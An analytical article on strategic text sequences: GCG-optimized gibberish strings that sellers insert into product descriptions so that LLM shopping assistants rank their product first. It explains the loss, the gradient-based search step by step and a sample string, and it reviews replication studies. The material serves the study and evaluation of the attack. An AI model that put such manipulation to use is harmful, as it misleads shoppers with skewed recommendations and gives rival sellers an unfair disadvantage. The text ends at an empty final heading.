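# Kumar and Lakkaraju's strategic text sequences for raising a product's rank in LLM recommendations

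## What a strategic text sequence is and how it is made

A strategic text sequence (STS) is a short string of computer-optimized text that a seller adds to a product's description so that a large language model (LLM) will recommend that product first. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) used an STS on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. It put a $199 coffee machine at the top of the list the model gave to a shopper who had asked for something affordable.

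Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 11 April 2024 and a revised version on 2 September 2024. Their method applies an algorithm from research on attacks against language models to a commercial goal, raising a product's rank in a list of recommendations.

### Where the string goes

When a shopper types a query into a shopping assistant that runs on an LLM, the system searches a catalog or the web for relevant product pages. It combines the query and the retrieved text into one long prompt and passes it to the model, which writes an answer, typically a numbered list. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, because the model draws on retrieved text as well as its training. *E-GEO* (Bagga and colleagues, 2025), a testbed for rewriting product descriptions, describes the same arrangement and treats the model as a re-ranker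 that orders the short list of products selected by retrieval. *StealthRank* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that such lists contain 8 to 100 items in practical systems.

Kumar and Lakkaraju's prompt begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions for the model to give a numbered list of products ranked according to the shopper's request. They then list ten fictitious coffee machines, one per line, in JSON, a common data format made of labeled fields. The fields are name, description, price, rating, capacity, and ideal user. The prompt ends with the shopper's query, a request for an affordable coffee machine. The model receives all of this as one continuous text that contains both a seller's words and the shopper's.

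The STS goes into one field of the target product, the one whose rank the seller wants to raise. In the example that the paper prints, the target is a machine called ColdBrew Master, and the string follows the words "Cold brew lovers" in the field for the ideal user. Part of it reads `formatted XVI RETedly_ _Hello necessarily phys*) ### Das Cold Elis$?`. It makes no claim about the machine and contains no instruction to the model that a person could recognize. (A later section takes up whether that garbled look gives the string away.)

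The STS is separate from the catalog's JSON format, which all ten products share whether or not the STS is present. Marketing articles sometimes confuse the two. Search Engine Journal's *How Much Can We Influence AI Responses?*, for example, describes the STS as "JSON-formatted text with product information". A seller who read the article and reformatted a product page as JSON would only reproduce the experiment's baseline, which has no STS.

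### What the seller can do

The seller controls its own product page and nothing else in the prompt. Kumar and Lakkaraju assume that the search step retrieves this page, since otherwise the string never reaches the model. They also restrict themselves to open models, whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. This white-box access lets a seller compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's output probabilities. With black-box access, which is all that most commercial systems allow, the seller can only send prompts and read answers. Kumar and Lakkaraju cite earlier evidence that strings from the same algorithm also affect black-box models such as GPT-4, though that evidence comes from a different task.

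The optimizer also needs the full prompt, including the system prompt, the nine rival entries and the shopper's exact words. A real seller wouldn't have these, and would have to guess at them or hope that a string tuned on one version of the prompt still works on another.

A strategic text sequence serves the same purpose as search engine optimization, which adjusts web pages so that they appear higher in unpaid search results. Search engine optimization specialists work on keywords, site structure and links from other sites, and learn by trial which changes raise a page's rank. A seller with white-box access to the language model can instead calculate which characters to add.

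### The quantity to minimize

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability that the model writes a particular phrase is therefore the probability of the phrase's first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

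Kumar and Lakkaraju choose a phrase they would like the model to write, "1. [Target Product Name]", and look for the string that makes this phrase most probable. Let $s$ be the string, $x(s)$ the whole prompt with $s$ in it, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the tokens of the phrase. The loss is

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_i \mid x(s),\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}\big)$$

and the STS is the string of the chosen length with the smallest $L(s)$ that the search can find. This is the cross-entropy loss, the same quantity that developers minimize when they train a language model. In training, however, the text stays fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the text changes.

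An example with invented probabilities shows how the loss behaves. Suppose the model splits "1. ColdBrew Master" into four tokens, and a better string changes their probabilities as follows.

| Token | Probability, poor string | Contribution to loss | Probability, better string | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Cold | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Brew | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
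| Master | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole phrase | 0.0017 | 6.37 | 0.171 | 1.77 |

The phrase has become a hundred times more probable, so the loss has fallen by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Nearly all of the improvement comes from making the model more likely to start its answer with a list and to name the target product. Once it has written "Cold", the rest of the name is almost certain to follow.

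Later work on ranking uses close variants. Tang and colleagues minimize the negative log-probability of the same phrase, along with terms that keep the added text fluent. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, divide the sum by the number of tokens $m$. This doesn't change which string is best, because $m$ is constant for a given phrase.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient, step by step

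Finding the best string is hard because there are so many. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a string with 20 slots has about $10^{90}$ possible values. Even changing only one slot of the current string gives about 640,000 candidates, and computing the exact loss of each would take a separate run of the model.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) avoids almost all of those runs. Zou, Wang and colleagues built it to defeat the safety training of chatbots and introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their loss has the same form as the one above, with a different target phrase.

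The algorithm uses gradients to guess which replacements are worth trying. At first sight this should not work, since a gradient describes the effect of a small change and there is no small change that leads from an asterisk to the word "Cold". The way round this, which *ADAPT* (2026) traces to Ebrahimi and colleagues in 2018, lies in how a model takes in a token. Each token has a number, and the model looks up the row with that number in a large table of vectors. Looking up a row gives the same result as multiplying the table by a "one-hot" vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a one in the token's place and zeros everywhere else. A lookup has no gradient, but a multiplication does. So a single backward pass through the model yields a number $g_{i,v}$ for every slot $i$ and every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and these numbers estimate the effect of a swap:

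$$L(s \text{ with } v \text{ in slot } i) \approx L(s) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,s_i}$$

The last term belongs to the current token $s_i$, so it is the same for every candidate. The most promising replacements are therefore the tokens with the most negative $g_{i,v}$. This estimate is linear, but the function is highly nonlinear and swapping a token is a large change. The estimate is accurate enough to shortlist candidates, but the algorithm has to test them properly before choosing one.

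One run goes like this:

1. Fill every slot with a dummy token. Kumar and Lakkaraju use asterisks.
2. Run the model on the full prompt, and compute the loss and the gradient numbers for every slot.
3. For each slot, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative numbers.
4. Make a batch of trial strings. Each is a copy of the current string with one change: a slot chosen at random receives a token drawn at random from that slot's shortlist.
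5. Run the model on each trial string to get its exact loss. The trial with the lowest loss becomes the current string, and the process returns to step 2.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best single swap among those it tries and doesn't look ahead, so it can miss two changes that help only when made together. Zou and colleagues' algorithm, as written, replaces the current string with the best trial even when that trial is worse, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next. Kumar and Lakkaraju run 2,000 iterations.

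Kumar and Lakkaraju describe GCG in a single sentence that does not quite match the procedure above. They write that each iteration picks an STS token at random and replaces it with one of the top $k$ tokens "with the highest gradient". This leaves out step 5, so a program that followed it would never check whether a swap helped. The useful tokens are also those with the most negative gradient of the loss, not the highest. Choosing one slot per iteration is closer to AutoPrompt, an older method that fixes a slot in advance and tests replacements only there. Zou and colleagues found that this difference matters a good deal. When they tried to force a model to produce an exact output, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%, and GCG stayed well ahead when both had the same number of trial runs. Anyone who rebuilt the method from Kumar and Lakkaraju's sentence alone would therefore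 get a much weaker optimizer, but they name GCG and cite Zou and colleagues for it, so the sentence is more likely a hasty summary than a description of a different algorithm.

GCG can be used to elicit harmless text as well as harmful output. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used it to make models reproduce sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and office emails, with gibberish strings of 20 tokens optimized over 1,000 iterations. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, they found a working string for 40% of the Wikipedia sentences and 20% of the email sentences. The success rate on this model was 71% for targets of up to 10 tokens but below 10% for targets of more than 22 tokens. They suggest that the gibberish mainly influences the first few tokens of the answer, after which the model follows its own preceding words. A list number and a product name make a very short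 target, which favors the seller. However, these percentages do not carry over directly to an STS, because Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish was the entire request, while an STS has to compete with nine other products and a shopper's request for something cheap.

### Shuffling the product list

Strings made this way tend to be brittle. When Cherepanova and Zou removed a single token from strings that worked, fewer than 20% of them still worked. A seller can keep its own string intact but can't control the text around it, and a real search tool might list the retrieved products in a different order each time. A string optimized for one order could work only because of an incidental detail, such as which rival's entry comes just before it.

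Kumar and Lakkaraju's remedy is to shuffle the list during optimization. At every iteration they draw a random order of the ten products and optimize the string against that order. Write $L(s; \pi)$ for the loss when the products appear in order $\pi$. With a fixed order, the algorithm minimizes $L(s; \pi_0)$ for one particular $\pi_0$. With shuffling, the goal becomes the average over all orders:

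$$\min_s \; \frac{1}{10!} \sum_{\pi} L(s; \pi)$$

There are 10!, or 3,628,800, orders, far too many to evaluate, so each iteration works with a sample of one.

Minimizing the average loss favors strings that work reasonably well in every order, more than maximizing the average probability of success would. Suppose there are only two orders, and again the probabilities are invented. One string gives the target phrase a probability of 0.5 in both orders, while another gives it 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other. The average probability is 0.5 for both strings, but the average loss is 0.69 for the first and 2.31 for the second, because the loss is logarithmic and rises steeply as the probability approaches zero.

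Sampling a single order makes the choice of swaps noisy. A swap may be chosen because it works well for the order sampled in that iteration, but make the sequence less effective in most other orders. Zou and colleagues took a more careful approach to a similar problem, finding one string that works on many different requests. They added up the gradients and losses over several prompts before choosing a swap, and added a new prompt only once the string succeeded on the earlier ones. This gives a steadier signal, but each trial string needs one run of the model for every prompt in the set. Kumar and Lakkaraju's version needs no more computation per iteration than optimizing for a fixed order.

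### The loss stands in for rank

The formula places the target phrase at the very start of the model's answer, but the answer that Kumar and Lakkaraju print opens with "Of course!" and an offer to help find an affordable machine before listing "1. ColdBrew Master". Although this doesn't match the formula, it is a complete success for the seller. Kumar and Lakkaraju also count it as a success, because they score rank by the order in which product names first appear and ignore any greeting.

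The two quantities do have a definite relation. The number $e^{-L(s)}$ is the probability that the answer begins with the target phrase. Every answer of that kind names the target first, but so does an answer that greets the shopper and then lists the target at the top. If the system samples from the model's probabilities as they stand, it follows that

$$e^{-L(s)} \le P(\text{the model names the target first})$$

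Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the probability that the product is ranked first. This bound can be far below the true probability. In the first invented example, the better string guarantees 17%, but the true figure might be 20% or 95%, depending on what the model writes after a greeting. The bound can also rise without any gain in rank. When the probability of "1." rose from 0.10 to 0.40 in that example, the change accounted for 1.4 of the 4.6 drop in loss, and it may mean only that the model had become less likely to open with a greeting.

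For the string to work in the printed answer, it must also have raised the probability of "ColdBrew" after a greeting, which the formula does not measure. Text that raises the probability at the point the formula measures would plausibly raise it after a greeting too. Zou and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they optimized only for the opening words of an answer and found that the rest tended to follow. An experiment would be needed to show that the string has this effect.

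Another possible explanation is that the program applies the loss later in the answer, where the list begins. Xing and colleagues diagram a setup like this, in which the model first writes a short pleasantry and the loss then compares the product it puts in first place with the product the attacker wants there. Such a loss would follow rank more closely, since suppressing the greeting would not reduce it. The README for the code accompanying *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* describes the main script as one that "optimizes the probability of the target product's rank being 1", but does not specify where in the answer the program computes the loss. The paper describes comparing the model's output with the string "1. [Target Product Name]", which better fits a loss applied at the start of the answer. Tang and colleagues also describe their version of the same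 objective as encouraging the model to put the product at the beginning of its output.

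## The coffee-machine experiments

Kumar and Lakkaraju chose each string for its low loss, then evaluated it by the target product's rank in Llama-2's answers. In one set of trials, every prompt listed the ten machines in the same order that GCG had used. In the other, the order changed from trial to trial. Both target products usually came first in the fixed-order trials, but strings optimized for that one order lost much of their effect when the order varied.

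### The catalog and the query

In every trial, the shopper asks for an affordable coffee machine, and Llama-2 chooses from the same ten fictitious products. The paper gives details of six of them, five in a sample prompt and one in a sample answer.

| Machine | Price | Rating | Capacity | Ideal for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrenchPress Classic | $29 | 4.1 | 4 cups | French press enthusiasts |
| SingleServe Wonder | $59 | 3.9 | 1 cup | Individuals on the go |
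| QuickBrew Express | $89 | 4.0 | 1 cup | Busy individuals |
| BrewMaster Classic | $129 | 4.2 | 12 cups | Home use |
| ColdBrew Master | $199 | 4.3 | 6 cups | Cold brew lovers |
| Grind&Brew Plus | $349 | 4.4 | 10 cups | Coffee purists |

Affordability is the only requirement in the query, so price gives a rough standard for judging the answers. However, ratings mostly rise with price, which gives some reason to recommend machines other than the cheapest if quality also counts.

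According to the README for Kumar and Lakkaraju's code, the catalog file lists the machines in increasing order of price. The sample prompt uses a different order, with ColdBrew Master ahead of the $129 and $59 machines, and the paper doesn't specify which of the two was the fixed order. If it was the price order, a model that favored the first few entries would have looked like one responding to the word "affordable".

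### How the program reads a rank

A product's rank depends on where its name first appears in the answer. The catalog has ten products, and any product the answer leaves out gets a rank greater than ten. The one answer the paper prints names only three machines, so the other seven share the bottom rank.

That answer ranks ColdBrew Master first, SingleServe Wonder second and Grind&Brew Plus third. The user asked for an affordable machine, but the answer recommends one that costs $349 and leaves out the $29 French press and the $89 QuickBrew Express. It ends by describing the $199 ColdBrew Master as relatively inexpensive and the $349 machine as having "a good balance of price and features".

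The string was meant to promote ColdBrew Master, not Grind&Brew Plus. Perhaps Llama-2 follows this query loosely even without an STS, in which case its ranking was easy to disrupt and a better ranker might be more resistant. Or the garbled text may have disrupted the whole answer, including the places below first. One printed answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Llama-2 does seem to consider price to some extent, since it almost never recommends ColdBrew Master without the string, but the list may have been in price order, which weakens even that evidence.

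The answer also repeats ColdBrew Master's catalog entry almost word for word and omits the garbled string. A shopper who read only the answer would see a normal product description. Lakkaraju said in *When LLMs Learn to Lie* (Communications of the ACM) that people can scroll through many pages of search results, but with a chatbot "you don't see anything beyond what the system shows you".

### Results with a fixed order

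Kumar and Lakkaraju chose ColdBrew Master to see whether a string could promote a product that doesn't suit the shopper's request. The machine almost never appeared in the ordinary recommendations, which they attribute to its $199 price. It went from unlisted to first place within the first 100 of 2,000 GCG iterations. They then evaluated the model 200 times with and without the finished string, and ColdBrew Master came first in most of the runs with it.

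They anticipated the objection that a shopper who wants something cheap probably won't buy a $199 machine even if it tops the list. Their second target, QuickBrew Express, costs $89 and usually ranks second without a strategic text sequence. It can rise only one place, but that could decide a sale between two products the shopper might actually buy.

QuickBrew Express's rank fell during the first few iterations, then rose to first and stayed there. The paper's text describes the recovery as quick, while the figure caption puts first place at iteration 1,000. The early fall is not surprising, because GCG optimizes the loss, and a half-finished string can lower the loss without improving the rank. QuickBrew Express never came first in the 200 evaluations without the STS, but was likely to come first with it.

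Oddly, the product in second place needed about ten times as many iterations as the one that wasn't on the list. GCG draws its trial swaps at random, so luck could account for the gap, and the paper describes only one fixed-order run for each target. The 200 evaluations measure how Llama-2's answers vary for one string, but not how the strings would vary if someone ran the search again. A second search from the same row of asterisks would probably produce a different string, whose success rate could also differ.

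The fixed-order test is also easy because it uses the same query, rival products and product order that GCG used during optimization. Success shows that the search can find a string that works for a known prompt, but a seller won't know the prompt.

### Results with a shuffled order

In the harder test, Kumar and Lakkaraju shuffled the ten products in each of 200 trials and ran Llama-2 on the same shuffled list with and without the strategic text sequence (STS). They counted a trial as an advantage if the target product ranked higher with the STS, a disadvantage if it ranked lower, and no advantage if its rank stayed the same.

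The ColdBrew string that GCG had optimized for a fixed order raised the product's rank in about 40% of the trials, made no difference in about 60%, and lowered the rank in a tiny fraction. With 200 trials, the sampling error on the 40% is about seven percentage points either way. The corresponding QuickBrew string helped about as often as it hurt.

Equally reliable strings could have produced both results, different as they look. ColdBrew Master normally has the bottom rank, so a string that fails can't lower it, whereas QuickBrew Express normally ranks second and can fall. Suppose that a string puts its product first in half of all orderings and removes it from the answer in the other half. The string gives a 50% advantage whether the product is otherwise always absent or always second, but it gives a 50% disadvantage only in the second case. The lack of disadvantages for ColdBrew Master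 is therefore weak evidence that its string was more reliable than QuickBrew Express's.

The 60% of trials with no change are more informative. If ColdBrew Master is nearly always absent from ordinary answers when the list is shuffled too, then in most of these trials it was also absent with the string. The string would then have failed to get the machine mentioned in more than half of the list orders.

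The 40% counts any rise in ColdBrew Master's rank, however large, so a rise from unlisted to third counts the same as a rise from unlisted to first. Since the machine hardly ever comes first without the string, the string put it first in at most roughly 40% of trials. The paper doesn't break down the shuffled trials by place, which a seller would want because the string was meant to put the product first.

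Llama-2's answers can vary from run to run, so two runs without any string would sometimes rank QuickBrew Express differently, and over many trials the rises and falls would balance. Kumar and Lakkaraju found the same balance with the fixed-order QuickBrew string in the shuffled test, so that test gives no sign that the string had any useful effect. Chance can't explain the ColdBrew result, where the rises far outnumber the falls.

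Both products did better when GCG shuffled the list during optimization. Kumar and Lakkaraju report that the advantage rose significantly and that the disadvantages were negligible for ColdBrew Master and minimal for QuickBrew Express. They show the size of these gains only in charts.

This is still the paper's best evidence that the method could work for a seller who doesn't control the order of the list. In 2,000 iterations GCG can sample at most 2,000 of the 3.6 million possible orders, so nearly every order in the test was one that hadn't been used to optimize the string. The QuickBrew result is more convincing because that product could have dropped in rank but seldom did. However, everything else in the prompt stayed the same, including the nine rivals and the shopper's exact words.

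### Missing comparisons

Kumar and Lakkaraju compare a product page with and without an STS, but they don't test other added text of the same length. A random string would show whether any odd text in a product's entry has a similar effect. A line of ordinary advertising, such as a claim that the machine is excellent value for money, would show whether a seller needs an optimizer.

The experiments offer a partial substitute for the random string. GCG starts from a row of asterisks, and early in the run ColdBrew Master was still unlisted and QuickBrew Express was still second, so filler alone apparently didn't promote either product. Strings optimized over shuffled product orders also beat strings optimized for one order in the same kind of test. The two kinds of string should have performed about the same if any gibberish worked equally well, so the particular tokens seem to matter.

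The study doesn't compare the optimized string with an ordinary advertising sentence or anything like one. This is the more serious gap, since a seller can write one for free, without access to the model's weights. The README specifies Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory for the optimization. Even a string that reliably beats an unaltered page might not be worth that expense if a plain sentence does nearly as well.

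The experiments also cover only two targets, one query, one catalog and one model. Real shoppers might ask for a quiet machine, a gift under $100 or the best espresso, and the same product page would be used for all of these requests. A string tuned to one request for something affordable could be useless for the others, or even lower the product's rank. The other nine sellers don't respond to the added string. The experiments don't show which product would rank first if several of them added their own strings, or whether the strings would cancel out.

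### Claims about shoppers and markets

Kumar and Lakkaraju describe their use of GCG as "more benign" than the usual attacks, which aim at harmful output or data theft. They write that a seller who wants visibility has no malicious intent. They also warn that strategic text sequences could give sellers an unfair advantage and distort competition. They compare the possible effect on online content to that of search engine optimization.

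"Benign" describes the seller's motive better than the result. In the printed answer, a shopper who asked for something affordable gets a recommendation for the $199 ColdBrew Master and a false assurance that it's relatively cheap, while the $29 and $89 machines lose their places on the list. If shoppers trust such answers, both they and the rival sellers are harmed. But the study measures only rank, with no human shoppers, clicks or purchases, and Kumar and Lakkaraju themselves doubt that many people would buy ColdBrew Master. The warning about markets is a reasonable extrapolation from the rankings, but the experiments don't test it.

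Some press coverage went further than the experiments did. The Guardian's *The chatbot optimisation game* (2024) said that adding the string to a coffee machine's page would make "any chatbots that discover the page" more likely to name the machine. Kumar and Lakkaraju had tested one open model, with the page already in its prompt. The article also suggested that a retailer could use the technique across a whole catalog, but the experiments promoted one product at a time. Communications of the ACM reported that the strings let the researchers bypass the guardrails built into language models. GCG was designed to do that, but a request for coffee machines doesn't trigger any guardrails, and Llama-2 was following the system prompt when it wrote a ranked list.

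Kumar and Lakkaraju end the paper by calling for safeguards and research on countermeasures. They also propose guidelines for the "responsible use" of strategic text sequences, which suggests they think some uses might be acceptable, though they don't give an example. Kumar told The Guardian that developers could design models to resist these sequences, but that it "remains an open question" whether a model can withstand every future method of attack.

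### Experiments described only with the code

The README covers a wider project than the paper. Kumar and Lakkaraju describe catalogs of books, cameras and coffee machines there, and a collection of political articles. They say the STS significantly raised the visibility of "several products and articles", and extend their warning from markets to the impartiality of public opinion. They don't say how many products and articles they tested, how many failed or how large the gains were.

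The code also has a transfer mode for models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. In the README's example, the program optimizes a string on Llama and Vicuna, another open model, then tests it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Such a test would address one of the paper's main gaps, since its only evidence on closed models comes from earlier GCG attacks on safety training. The README gives instructions for the test but no result.

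In the revised version of their paper, Kumar and Lakkaraju report only the coffee-machine experiments on Llama-2. Kumar's personal website, *Aounon Kumar*, lists the work as a preprint and mentions no later version with the books, cameras, articles or GPT-3.5 tests. The latest news item on the site dates from August 2024. Tang and colleagues use all three product catalogs, which they call STSData and which contain ten products each, to compare the STS with newer methods.

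## Repeat tests by other researchers

Three later studies tested the STS method on other open models. They used STSData, the three ten-product catalogs that Kumar and Lakkaraju released with their code. Tang and colleagues found a clear effect on one of four models. Xing and colleagues tested the same four models and found no gain on any of them. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, measured an average gain of about an eighth of a place in the ranking.

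### Mean ranks on four models

Tang and colleagues ran STS as a baseline for their own method, StealthRank. They had ChatGPT rewrite the JSON catalog entries as ordinary prose, and used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as rankers. GCG searched for 30-token strings. At each step it shortlisted 256 replacements for each position, giving 7,680 possible single swaps, and tested 20 strings drawn from these. Kumar and Lakkaraju's paper doesn't give the number tested per step, so it's hard to tell whether this search was weaker than the original.

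The result is the target product's mean rank, where 1 is best. Tang and colleagues don't report the mean without a string, but it can be estimated. If every product in a catalog takes a turn as the target, and every answer ranks all ten, the mean is (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5, whichever products the model prefers. Tang and colleagues seem to have used every product. Their ranks for the ten-product catalogs are multiples of a tenth, and their ranks for eight-product lists from another dataset are mostly multiples of an eighth, as one trial per product would produce.

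Xing and colleagues also ran STS as a baseline for a new method, in a paper published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They used the same prose catalogs, four models and string length. They shuffled the product list before each run and ran ten trials per product with different random seeds. The table gives both sets of STS results. For Xing and colleagues, the last column is the average of the three catalogs.

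| Paper | Model | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| | Mistral-7B | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| | Vicuna-7B | 7.3 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Xing and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.70 | 6.83 | 5.85 | 6.46 |
| | DeepSeek-7B | 6.09 | 6.52 | 6.52 | 6.38 |
| | Mistral-7B | 5.85 | 5.61 | 5.59 | 5.68 |
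| | Vicuna-7B | 6.30 | 6.91 | 6.04 | 6.42 |

In Tang and colleagues' test, the strings raised products by about two places on average on Llama-3.1-8B. With one trial for each of 30 products, the standard error of the mean is about half a place at most, so chance is unlikely to explain this gain. The one-place gain on DeepSeek-7B is borderline, and the results on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B are what we would expect if the strings had no effect.

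All twelve of Xing and colleagues' catalog means are worse than 5.5, but this doesn't necessarily show that the strings pushed products down, because 5.5 is too low a baseline if the model leaves products out of its answers. Xing and colleagues print an example in which a camera from a list of ten has rank 11, so an omitted product evidently counts as eleventh. If every answer left out three products, the mean would be 6.1 even without a string. With four left out, it would be 6.5.

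They tested a variant of their own method that adds readable text without trying to raise the product's rank, but they didn't report a run on unaltered catalogs. The variant is close to the control that the 2024 experiments lacked. On Llama-3.1-8B, its mean rank was 5.81, compared with 6.46 for STS, so the optimized strings did no better than filler. The optimized strings may have done worse because a garbled entry makes the model more likely to skip the product, though nobody has checked this.

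### An unseen prompt and thirty targets

Nimase and colleagues built GEO-BENCH to compare 15 ways of raising an item's rank under the same conditions. For STS, they ran the released code on Llama-3.1-8B for 500 iterations, shuffling the product order during optimization. They then tested the resulting strings on the same model with a different ranking prompt. This test is closer to a real seller's position, since a seller wouldn't normally know a shopping site's prompt.

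Nimase and colleagues prompted the model for "a coffee machine", for instance, without Kumar and Lakkaraju's condition that it be affordable. They gave each product's name and description and told the model to rank all the products. Each of the 30 products in STSData was the target once. The full benchmark has 729 targets from five datasets, but the STS code produced valid strings only for these 30. It failed even on four other catalogs that Kumar and Lakkaraju had released with it. Nimase and colleagues don't explain why the other strings were invalid.

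They shuffled each list into ten random orders, ran the model on all ten with and without the added text, and took the target's median rank in each case. With $r_b$ for the median before the edit, $r_a$ for the median after it and $L$ for the number of products, the normalized rank gain is

$$\text{NRG} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}$$

A move from last place to first scores 1, and staying in the same place scores 0. A product that starts in second place can score at most 1/9 in a list of ten, and one that starts first can't gain. So when each product is the target once, even a perfect method would average only about 0.5.

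STS averaged 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.022. Multiplying by 9 gives an average gain of about 0.12 places across the 30 products. The interval is rough because it rests on only three product lists, but even its upper end is a fifth of a place. None of the targets moved up to first.

The same strings gained 0.009 on Qwen2.5-14B and 0.019 on Mistral-7B, two models that GCG hadn't used. These differences are too small to interpret individually. But a string that exploited some peculiarity of Llama-3.1-8B should have worked best on that model, and there is no sign that it did. Optimizing the strings on Llama's weights apparently helped little once the prompt changed.

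No other method exceeded 0.063 on the STSData catalogs, equivalent to a little over half a place, although the strongest reached 0.32 on another dataset. Only StealthRank moved any STSData product into first place, and it did so for one of 30. The catalogs therefore partly explain the low STS figure, at least with this prompt and scoring method.

GEO-BENCH also includes a method close to the ordinary advertising sentence that was missing from the 2024 experiments. A language model writes a short persuasive addition to the description in a single attempt, with no access to the ranker. Its gain on STSData was 0.020. Both gains are tiny, so they don't show that advertising copy beats STS, but here a seller would have gained nothing extra from the optimization.

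### Why the results differ

The papers differ in so many ways that no single comparison isolates a cause. The table sets out the main differences.

| | Kumar and Lakkaraju | Tang and colleagues | Xing and colleagues | Nimase and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | Llama-2 | Four models | Same four models | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Product text | JSON | Prose | Prose | Name and description |
| Test prompt | Same as in optimization | Apparently the same | Apparently the same | Different |
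| Targets | Two, chosen by hand | Apparently all 30 | Apparently all 30 | All 30 |
| Target's place during optimization | Fixed or shuffled | Last | Not given | Shuffled |
| Score | Share of trials | Mean rank | Mean rank | Median over ten orders |

Nimase and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much such choices matter. They took texts that StealthRank's released code had produced for Llama-3.1-8B and scored them with two evaluation scripts. The texts gained 0.43 on STSData (nearly four places) with StealthRank's own script, but 0.03 (about a quarter of a place) with GEO-BENCH's.

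The higher figure is close to the ceiling of 0.5 and fits the mean rank of 1.46 that Tang and colleagues published for StealthRank on this model, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.45. So the earlier result seems to be reproducible under its own script, but it gives very little evidence of what happens under another one.

The two scripts differed in the format of the product list, the wording of the query, the scoring over ten orders, and the chat template. A chat template marks where the instructions and the user's message begin and end. StealthRank's code wrapped prompts for Llama-3.1 in the template for Llama-2, an older model with different markers. Nimase and colleagues didn't test the four differences separately, but they did optimize new StealthRank texts with the correct template. These texts gained 0.04 on STSData, hardly more than the old ones, so using the correct template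 during optimization was not enough to restore the effect.

Part of the fall could come from GEO-BENCH's use of a product's median rank across the ten orders. Suppose a product normally ranks tenth and a string lifts it to first in four of the ten orders. Its mean rank improves by 3.6 places, but its median rank is still 10, so its normalized rank gain is zero. The ColdBrew Master string that Kumar and Lakkaraju optimized for a fixed order helped in about 40% of shuffled trials, so it might have scored zero on this measure. Using the median also means that a target counts as first only if it comes first in at least six of the ten orders. Xing and colleagues averaged ranks instead and still found no gain, so the median can't account for all of the weak results.

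The change of prompt is the most plausible reason for the gap between GEO-BENCH's results and the 2024 paper's, because GCG tunes a string to the exact text around it. In a different task, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes earlier tests that computed GCG's loss with one template and evaluated the strings with another, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was. But Nimase and colleagues don't report how their STS strings performed under the prompt that GCG had used, so it is unclear whether the strings failed because the prompt changed or because the search never found effective ones.

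The search may have failed, since it ran for 500 iterations, a quarter of the number in the 2024 experiments. One of the two original targets needed about 1,000 iterations to reach first place even with a fixed product order, and shuffling the products presumably slows the search.

Xing and colleagues shuffled the list in their tests so that the target's position wouldn't bias the results. They write that earlier evaluations of both STS and StealthRank always put the target last, but this doesn't match the earlier papers. Kumar and Lakkaraju's sample prompt has the target third, and they also ran shuffled trials. Tang and colleagues write that they put the target last during optimization but at a random position in the test. Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University co-wrote both the StealthRank paper and the Xing paper, so the later description may be a correction based on how the code really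 worked, but this isn't stated in either paper.

If the target did stay last, Tang and colleagues' test was easy, much like the fixed-order trials of 2024, because the string would have been in the same place as during optimization, at the end of the product list. That could explain why STS's mean rank on Llama-3.1-8B was 3.5 in their test and 6.46 in Xing and colleagues'. The mean rank for StealthRank's texts changed in the same direction, from 1.8 on the coffee machines in Tang and colleagues' test to 7.34 in Xing and colleagues', which also suggests that the gap comes from a difference in the tests rather than something peculiar to STS.

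One of the two original targets, ColdBrew Master, started at the bottom of the list, whereas the later averages cover all ten products, including those that already ranked near the top. This makes the later average gains look smaller, but it can't make a strong effect disappear. If strings regularly took products to first place, the mean rank would be close to 1 whatever the starting positions. The two original targets may also have been unusually easy to promote. Separate results for those two would have tested this, but the later papers give only averages.

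Tang and colleagues' results don't fit well with the idea that newer models resist the strings better. Of the four models they tested, STS had its best mean rank on Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, and its worst on Vicuna-7B, which is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2 and so the closest of the four to the original ranker. Llama-2 itself may still have been easy to manipulate, but nobody has run it beside the others on the same prompt.

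The remaining differences are harder to judge. Tang and colleagues and Xing and colleagues both used prose instead of JSON. That change can't explain why their results disagree with each other, but it might help explain why both found a smaller effect than the 2024 paper. String length probably doesn't explain the differences. Xing and colleagues found that longer optimized texts generally worked better for their own method, and 30 tokens is plenty for GCG.

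### How much weight the reruns can bear

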